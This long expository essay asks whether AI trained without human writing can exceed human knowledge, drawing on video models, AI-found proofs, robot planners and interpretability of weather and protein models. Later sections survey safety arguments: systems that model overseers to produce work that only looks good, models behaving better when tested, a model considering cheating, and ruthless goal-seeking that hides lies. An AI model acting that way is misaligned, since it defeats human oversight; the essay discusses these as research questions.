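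The effect of the data source also depends on whether a model's ability comes mainly from computation inside the network or from long chains of written steps. A network does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether the author wrote the sentence in a second or worked on it for a day. If this internal computation is the main source of ability, better prediction could take the model directly beyond human skill. A model that relies mainly on written steps has learned a human way of reasoning, so any advantage over people has to come from taking more steps or choosing them better.

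A model trained to imitate can also outperform its sources when they make different mistakes. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chess games by fairly weak players, rated no higher than 1,000. It played at about 1,500 when it almost always chose the move it rated most probable. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the others split evenly among six bad ones. A network that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most common move plays it every time. This method fails when most people share a mistake, as with the broken mirror.

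### Levine's version of Plato's cave

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for a different kind of human limit in his 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave*. He asks why language models developed broad reasoning and video models did not, even though video contains far more detail about the physical world and video models also learn by prediction. He argues that text records the results of human thinking, so a model that learns to predict text recovers many of those results, as if from an indirect scan of people's brains. He compares human writing to the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave.

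On this view, language models have acquired the products of human minds but not the ability to learn from the world, which created those products. Such a model could match people on every subject they have written about and still be poor at learning something new from experience. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* describes a rival theory, in which predicting the next token leads language models to build a model of the world itself. The theory's supporters cite benchmark scores and the similarity between large models' representations. As the disputes over measurement show, that similarity is clearer for broad categories than for details.

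Levine still sees uses for text in robotics. In his interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he says language models have a kind of common sense that researchers had no idea how to produce five years earlier. A robot can use a language model to predict what might happen on a floor marked as slippery, instead of learning by falling over. His company, Physical Intelligence, also found that once a robot was fairly competent, people could improve it by telling it in words what to do next.

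He expects further progress to come from robots' own experience. A robot that folds a T-shirt badly can see the mistake and try again, while a person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never notice. His argument is more about feedback than about the original training data, and mathematics is an example of what a language model can do when feedback is reliable.

### Reasoning with video

Google's Veo 3 has made Levine's puzzle less stark. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the model zero-shot, meaning on tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. The model received a first frame and a written instruction, such as to move a red circle through a maze to a green one. The team tried 62 kinds of task informally and measured performance on seven others.

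Veo 3 found a correct path through 78% of 5-by-5 mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. If all the mazes were equally hard, those figures would correspond to success rates of about 14% per attempt for Veo 3 and 1.5% for Veo 2. In a test of visual analogies, Veo 3 could apply a change of colour or size to a new object. When the change was a reflection or rotation, it scored below the 33% expected from guessing, which points to a systematic error.

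Not all of this ability comes from video. A language model rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so the video generator presumably solved those largely by itself. But when Gemini received the mazes as text characters, it did better than Veo 3 on small mazes and worse only on 9 by 9 ones.

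The model also picked up human filming habits. When asked to colour in each object in a picture, it scored 0.74 out of 1 if the instruction specified a green background and 0.66 if it specified a white one. The team suggests this is because film-makers often use green screens.

A year later, in the test by Luo and colleagues, video models were still far behind vision-language models on problems that depend on precise physical detail. Levine's theory would explain this, but so would video having little learnable structure per token, as Finzi and colleagues estimated. Video models may also be behind because they have had less training after pretraining. Wiedemer and colleagues liken Veo 3 to a language model before instruction tuning, and they expect Veo 3 to improve with further training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

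To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train a video model without captions or help from a language model, then give it the same kind of further training that language models receive. The Veo 3 experiments don't do this, so they show that video models can learn some general skills but not how much video alone contributes.

### Proofs that no person had found

The clearest evidence against a human ceiling on capability comes from theoretical computer science. The problem 3-SAT asks whether a list of conditions can all be met at once, where each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value, true or false. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was the claim that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Researchers assumed it in deriving many other results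 about how hard problems are.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the main factor in the new algorithm's running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent still grows with n, but eventually more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic had independently found a similar result, and its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model discovered the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input.

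The discovery is a fact about computation, and the algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about two functions of a square grid of numbers. For the grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger determinants have shortcuts that keep the number of additions and multiplications manageable, and the theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, in Anthropic's proof, a grid of n rows needs at least

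2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

operations. Any fixed power n^k equals 2^(k log n), so this lower bound eventually exceeds every such power. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly lower bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

OpenAI's AI also settled how fast two large grids of numbers can be multiplied. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the best possible exponent was 2, but the AI proved that it is 9/4 (Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). Aaronson had doubted the majority view, so human writing probably contained both opinions. Still, a model that could only repeat the most common expert belief wouldn't have found this proof.

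### What the proofs leave open about pretraining

These results show that a model trained largely on human writing can do something no person had done. They don't show that predicting text was enough to produce this ability, because developers also train leading language models by reinforcement after pretraining. Reinforcement makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and can teach it methods that weren't in the text.

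The models also had a great deal of computing time. Producing Anthropic's algorithm took 14 million tokens, roughly 110 books of 500,000 characters. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents for a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The prompt for another OpenAI proof had the model divide the work among up to 64 agents, which Scientific American describes as a known way to reduce false proofs. Software such as Lean can check each step of a formal proof. None of these projects isolated the effect of pretraining, which would require changing the pretraining data and keeping the rest the same.

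Human writing contributed more than practice in prediction. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper has 92 references. Its proof of VP ≠ VNP uses diagonalization, a technique that Fortnow reviewed in 2000, and a variant of one of Volker Strassen's methods. But another of OpenAI's proofs looks much less familiar. It settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, said that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" and is impossible to read without AI help (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*).

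The same systems fail on most hard problems. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems in the batch that included the Unique Games proof. The largest open problem in the field is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicts that neither people nor machines will settle it in his lifetime, because nobody has a good approach. A commenter replies that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, and that proving a sphere packing optimal once seemed just as hopeless.

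Fortnow's forecast deserves some caution, because he admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he didn't foresee AI finding proofs within five years. Even if he is right about P versus NP, the obstacle he describes is a lack of methods, which a model trained on genomes or weather maps would also face.

### Knowledge of one domain and knowledge of many

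Mathematics suits language models unusually well because text contains the axioms and software can check the answers. Text limits what a model can learn much sooner in weather forecasting and molecular biology, because nobody has written down how each possible state of the atmosphere develops or how each protein folds. Models trained on measurements have learned things in these domains that aren't in any text. Weather models of this kind now forecast ordinary weather better than physics-based models by most scores, and molecular models predict how familiar drug molecules fit into proteins more accurately than conventional docking programs.

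Step 4 is therefore right that such models can exceed human knowledge, but other models can too. Models trained on measurements are also narrow. GraphCast forecasts weather and AlphaFold 3 predicts molecular structures, but neither can do the other's task. A language model can discuss both subjects because people write about both, and often explain how one subject affects another. Breadth may depend more on how varied a dataset is than on its source. Web video is also varied, and Veo 3 can do many tasks that nobody trained it to do. None of the experiments described here tests whether one model trained on weather, genomes and orbits would develop general reasoning.

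More physical data won't always provide that variety. Forty years of ERA5 states at six-hour intervals come to about 58,000 states of 74 million numbers each, or 4.3 trillion numbers. That is broadly similar to the trillions of tokens used to train large language models. But the weather data describe a single atmosphere, each state closely resembles the one before, and a year of new weather takes a year to collect. A finer grid would add more numbers but would still cover the same hurricanes.

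Data for robots are scarcer still. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* predicts that recordings from robots and wearable sensors won't reach the scale of the internet in the foreseeable future. It also takes as a premise that, for generalization in the physical world, a better architecture or more computing power can help a system approach the limit set by its data but can't raise that limit. In mathematics, however, reinforcement learning and long calculations have already taken models beyond what was in their training text.

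### The need for experiments

Some physical knowledge isn't in any existing record, however large. According to the roadmap paper, the most important events, such as rare equipment failures, may never appear in a fixed dataset. Similarly, records of undisturbed cells don't fully show which genes control which others. To get this knowledge, someone has to intervene and record the result. This limit applies to models trained on physical data as much as to those trained on text.

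Protein design already combines general-purpose models, specialised models and experiments. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude, a general-purpose model, uses specialised structure-prediction and design models to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, with a computing budget of up to $10,000 per target. An internal general-purpose model later rewrote the code of more than 30 specialised models in under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average.

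The general model plans and writes code, while the specialised models supply what they learned from sequences and structures. Neither kind of model can establish whether a new protein binds. Anthropic and the company Adaptyv Bio have announced laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs from a competition. The results will provide information that neither kind of model could have learned from its training data.

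## How to predict the behaviour of models trained without human writing

According to step 5 of the escape argument, asking what a person would write no longer predicts the behaviour of a model trained on physical data, but people may have other ways to predict it. For example, someone who doesn't know how GraphCast works can still make a good guess at its forecast for tomorrow, because the forecast will probably be close to tomorrow's actual weather.

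### The source as a guide

A reference process is something outside a model that an observer can use to guess the model's output. It is a person writing for a language model, the atmosphere for a weather model, and the molecules for a co-folding model.

A human reference process is convenient because readers can imagine how a person might continue a sentence. They have to wait or run a physics-based simulation to find out what the atmosphere will do, but this gives them one definite answer to compare with the model's output, whereas a sentence usually has many acceptable continuations.

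The source predicts the model exactly as well as the model predicts the source. If a model forecasts 24 °C and the temperature turns out to be 21 °C, the atmosphere was 3 °C off as a guide to the model, just as the model was 3 °C off as a guide to the atmosphere. An observer who wants to predict the forecast before the weather happens must also estimate the weather, and the two errors can add up:

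|M − G| ≤ |M − R| + |R − G|

If the model's forecast M is within 2 °C of the real temperature R, and the observer's guess G is within 1 °C of R, then G can differ from M by up to 3 °C.

Repeated checks can measure how reliably the real system's behaviour predicts the model's. If 1,000 independent forecasts pass without a serious failure, the true failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence (roughly three divided by the number of checks). This bound holds only for conditions like those checked. The networks that Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones scored normally on everyday weather, but the real atmosphere was a poor guide to their forecasts for a Category 5 storm.

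Sometimes neither human judgement nor physics is a good guide to what a model will do. Someone who expected models to match a chemist or a physics-based simulation would probably have been wrong about the co-folding models that left ATP in pockets where it should no longer bind, and about the video models that failed the Flip Test.

The training data would have been a better guide to how the co-folding models behave, since the data contain almost no examples of ligands that don't bind. But training data can also mislead, as they would have for anyone who expected the video generator Wan to copy the nearest lamp in its training clips. It is often hard to know in advance whether a model will copy a familiar case, level off or extrapolate when it goes outside its training data.

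### From a predictor to an agent

GraphCast only outputs weather forecasts. It is a predictor, meaning it estimates what will happen without favouring any outcome, whereas an agent chooses actions according to how well their expected results meet a goal. People may evacuate a city because of a GraphCast forecast, but training on past weather doesn't reward the model for how people respond.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built around a predictor. The team started with Meta's video model and trained a second network, with about 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. The recordings were not labelled with the task or whether it succeeded. The network learned to predict how the scene changes when the arm makes a given movement.

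To make the arm do something useful, the team added a planner that looks for the action a with the lowest cost:

cost(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here z is the video model's internal description of the current camera image, z_goal is its description of an image of the desired result, s is the position of the arm's gripper, and P is the predictor. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The robot chooses each movement as follows:

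1. A person supplies a picture of the desired result, and the video model converts it and the current camera image into lists of numbers.
2. The planner draws 800 possible movements at random.
3. The predictor estimates what the scene would look like after each one.
4. The planner keeps the movements whose predicted results come closest to the goal and draws new candidates near them. It does this ten times.
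5. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new image, and the search starts again.

On two robot arms in laboratories that weren't in the training data, the system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of 20 attempts. With a box it succeeded in 65%. For these tasks, people had to supply an outline of the plan as well as the goal. They gave the system three goal images, which showed the arm holding the object, the object near its destination and the object in place. The planner worked towards the first image for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four.

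The predictor does not favour any arrangement of cups. If the goal were a picture of a cup on its side, the same weights would help the arm tip the cup over. The formula compares whole images, so it would penalise knocking over a second cup in view, but not breaking something outside the camera's view.

The predictor still affects what the arm does. In one test, the best-scoring movement was only about half as long as the correct one. The network also has to infer from the image which way each command will move the arm, and Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. Errors accumulate with each prediction, which makes long plans unreliable.

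The planner was compared with Octo, a model trained to copy the movements of human operators. Octo put the cup in the right place in 15% of attempts. An observer could predict Octo's next movement by asking what an operator would do, but would need the goal image, the cost function and some knowledge of the predictor's mistakes to predict the planner's.

### Human behaviour in video

V-JEPA 2 trained on no written text before the robot experiments, but its training videos showed a great deal of human behaviour. When Assran and colleagues filtered their largest collection of YouTube footage, they kept scenes that resembled existing datasets, most of which consisted of recordings of people doing things. This filtering raised the model's average score on object and action recognition tests.

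They also tested whether the model had learned what people tend to do next, using video from cameras that people wore while they cooked. Each clip ended one second before a new action. The team trained a small classifier on V-JEPA 2's internal states to choose among 3,568 actions, such as washing the sink. Averaged over the kinds of action, its top five predictions included the right one 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Some of its wrong predictions were sensible. For example, when someone was about to wash a sink, its predictions included turning on the water as well as washing the sink.

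V-JEPA 2 therefore contains at least a rudimentary human model, a component that represents how people think or act. Asking what a person would do helps predict this part of its behaviour, so step 5 fails for models trained on this kind of video. The classifier was less accurate when predicting more than one second ahead, and all the footage came from kitchens.

### The case for leaving people out

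Some safety researchers would rather build systems without models of humans. In 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that such models make a system harder to check. People who judge a system's work can catch its mistakes as long as those mistakes don't depend on what the judges would notice. A system that models its judges could find work that looks good to them but isn't, so their approval would no longer be an independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that a detailed enough model of a person might have experiences that matter morally, or might pursue goals of its own.

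Garrabrant later put more weight on monitoring. If overseers can partly read the internal states of a system that works on physics, they can treat any sign that it is reasoning about people as a warning. A system that helps people has to reason about them all the time, so its overseers must tell honest help from manipulation. He expects this to be much harder than spotting reasoning about people in a physics system.

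Evan Hubinger's 2020 STEM AI proposal builds on this idea. Developers would train a system only on problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and use interpretability tools to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. Hubinger recognised that many valuable jobs, such as personal assistance, require knowledge of people. A STEM AI could still speed up research, perhaps including AI safety research.

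Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that it makes sense to steer AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. But he objects that avoiding human models means giving up valuable oversight of how a system reasons. When people judge a system's reasoning as well as its answers, their judgments contain information about people, which the system will learn. If they judge only the answers, the system may reach them by a dangerous method.

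Garrabrant accepts that a system that develops its own way of reasoning brings a different risk, because its methods may be alien and hard to follow. He thinks both risks are serious enough to work on and that researchers have neglected the approach without human models. Shah thinks that approach is far less likely to succeed, partly because learning from people how to reason is much easier than discovering it from scratch.

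They also differ over how long a system's ignorance of people would protect anyone. Shah largely accepts that a system somewhat more capable than people couldn't deceive them without knowing much about them. But a far more capable system with its own goals might want more resources, discover that people control them, and learn about people quickly. Garrabrant doesn't propose keeping the restriction forever, since people's values must eventually be taken into account.

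AlphaFold is the best existing example for Garrabrant's side. It does useful science, and modelling people would do little to improve its predictions, but it is a narrow predictor. The systems that made the mathematical discoveries of 2026 were general models, but they were trained on human writing, so they don't show that a general STEM AI would work without it.

### The case for human-like models

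The opposite view is that learning from people is part of what makes present AI systems understandable. In December 2025, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, gave a talk on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be. He examined an argument from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument is roughly that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, that the world they would most want would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent system could bring that world about.

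Carlsmith thinks pretraining on human writing is one reason to doubt the first part. Such pretraining gives a model concepts such as good and bad, from which later training can build its motives. Evolution could not build motives from a concept of reproductive success, because the animals it acted on had no such concept. He still finds strange motives plausible. One OpenAI model, while considering whether to cheat on a task, repeatedly wrote the phrase "they parted illusions" for no obvious reason.

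He thinks strange motives wouldn't guarantee a catastrophe. A small change to a picture of a gorilla can make an image classifier label it a school bus, yet these classifiers label most new pictures correctly. Similarly, an AI system could behave oddly on some unfamiliar inputs without doing anything disastrous on the ones that matter. But he also says that building alien, hard-to-predict minds should scare people, especially as those minds become more capable.

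Human-likeness can also be dangerous. After training on bad code, some language models behave badly in general. Carlsmith compares this to working out what kind of person would write such code. A human-like character might also react badly to being an AI, a situation no person has ever been in.

He proposes to study how training generalizes by training a model in some way, testing it on a new kind of input and observing what it does. This method fails if a capable model deliberately behaves better during tests. A weather model has no goal that such deception would serve, so its failures are easier to study than an agent's, whatever data the agent learned from.

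Steven Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), about artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives a stronger reason to value human data. If an AI system could run innovative companies for years or invent new branches of science, something must explain how it finds good actions. Byrnes sees two explanations that work in practice. The first is imitating people, which he thinks accounts for almost all the ability of current language models. Most people aren't ruthless, so a system that imitates them isn't ruthless by default. The second is consequentialism, by which he means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them.

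Byrnes argues that search of the second kind is ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. A system with the goal of making a person happy might drug them, and one that loses points for lying might learn to avoid getting caught. He thinks that imitation alone can't take AI far beyond human knowledge, so developers will eventually rely on consequentialism. People invented language, science and industry without outside help, but he doubts that millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years could do anything similar.

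Commenters on the post raised several objections:

- People pursue long-term goals and mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes replies that evolution gave them social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into AI.
- Developers could keep training a model's character while it learns new things. He expects the effect of that training to fade as the model learns more and more from whether its actions succeed.
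- Imitation and consequentialism may not be the only options. He answers that if there were another plausible route to superintelligence, he would probably have heard of it, which is a weak reason to rule one out.

Language models have since proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. That counts against his view that they will always stay close to what people have written. It doesn't refute the warning about ruthlessness, because he also predicts ruthlessness if language models go beyond that writing by learning from results.

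V-JEPA 2's planner is a very small-scale example of the class of systems that worries Byrnes. Another commenter pointed out that a planner can also exploit errors in its own predictor. If all 800 candidate movements are equally good and the predictor's errors follow a normal distribution, the movement that looks best will, on average, look about three standard deviations better than it is. Searching more candidates widens this gap, so adding computing power to a planner can make its behaviour harder to predict from its stated goal.

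Carlsmith's hope for human-like motives depends on human content in the training data, and Byrnes's exception for imitators requires people to imitate. Neither reassurance applies to an agent built on a model of weather or molecules, so its developers would have to put every restraint into its cost function or its later training. This doesn't make GraphCast or AlphaFold dangerous, because neither chooses actions.

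### Features inside weather models

If nobody can predict a model by analogy with people, it might help to look at its internal states. GraphCast represents the atmosphere as 40,962 points on a mesh, with a list of 512 numbers at each point. A single number in the list tends to respond to many unrelated things. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list h as a sum of simpler parts:

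h ≈ b + Σ zₖdₖ

Each feature dₖ is a fixed pattern of 512 numbers, zₖ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The autoencoder had 4,096 features but could use at most 32 at any point, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific.

MacMillan and Ouellette then looked for a feature that was active where there were tropical cyclones. They measured the match with the F1 score, which is twice the number of active points that were also cyclone points, divided by the number of active points plus the number of cyclone points. The best feature scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single number from the original lists. When they made this feature more or less active during a forecast, the predicted storms became stronger or weaker.

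Two other features rose and fell with the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic, although sea ice isn't among GraphCast's variables. This is only a correlation, but GraphCast may have inferred the ice from its effects on the air. This matters for proposals such as STEM AI, because leaving something out of a dataset doesn't ensure that a model learns nothing about it. A capable enough model might infer facts about people from traces they leave in physical data.

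The features themselves are less stable than their names suggest. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, with different random starting points, and compared them on 205 cyclones. The F1 score of the best cyclone feature ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. They also measured how widely information about cyclones is spread, using an effective number of features:

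N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total match. If ten features contribute equally, N is 10. In their main autoencoder it was 18.5 for a cyclone's position, 59.5 for the shape of its pressure field and 703 for its intensity. An auditor who watched a single "cyclone feature" would therefore see only part of what GraphCast represents about a storm, and the part would depend on the autoencoder.

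GraphCast also relies on features that have no obvious physical meaning. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, shifted the input weather to other longitudes and found features that stayed at the same points of the mesh instead of moving with the weather. Removing one of them raised the error by 19% in two-day forecasts of the height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere. Removing a feature that covered a similar area of land had almost no effect. Many of the other features tied to the mesh mattered less, but an audit limited to physically meaningful features would have missed this one.

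Gu and Last then tried to correct GraphCast's known tendency to underestimate how much fast-growing cyclones strengthen. They amplified a feature associated with rising, stormy air in forecasts of seven such storms. With the best setting for each storm, the typical error in central pressure fell by 51%, but they could identify that setting only after the event. When they chose the setting for each storm from the other six, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the unmodified forecast. Amplifying a feature for rotating air near the surface reduced the error to 2.5 hPa. Simply adding the average error from the other storms to the forecast did slightly better, at 2.3 hPa.

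All these errors are relative to ERA5, in which the seven storms are more than 40 hPa too weak. The experiment is good evidence that the features influence GraphCast's forecasts, but much weaker evidence that adjusting them would improve forecasts of real storms.

### Features inside biological models

Evo 2's developers reported a feature for prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only at prophages, but in others it was noisy or responded to something else. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.636 after the team smoothed and filtered its signal. A classifier trained on Evo 2's internal states scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79.

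It is impressive that the feature works this well without training on labelled prophages, but it is less reliable than its name suggests. Someone who saw it only in the genomes where it works cleanly would overestimate how well they understood the model. The scores may be slightly too low, because Lindsey and colleagues also found 22 likely prophages missing from the reference list.

Smaller models have recognisable features too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) found features that match the short stretches of DNA where proteins attach to control genes.

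Naming features by hand is slow, and the largest attempts use language models instead. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder for a protein model with six billion weights. The autoencoder uses 64 of its 16,384 features for each amino acid. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5 described every feature, assigning 2,984 features to places where other molecules bind and 1,189 to the chemical reactions that enzymes speed up.

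These descriptions still depend on human writing, because GPT-5 learned biology largely from text. It may describe a new pattern in familiar terms, and a plausible description isn't evidence that the protein model uses the feature in that way. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect, as Gu and Last did. But even Gu and Last explained GraphCast's errors after they had occurred. They leave open whether a feature's activity before a storm strengthens could show how much correction the forecast needs.
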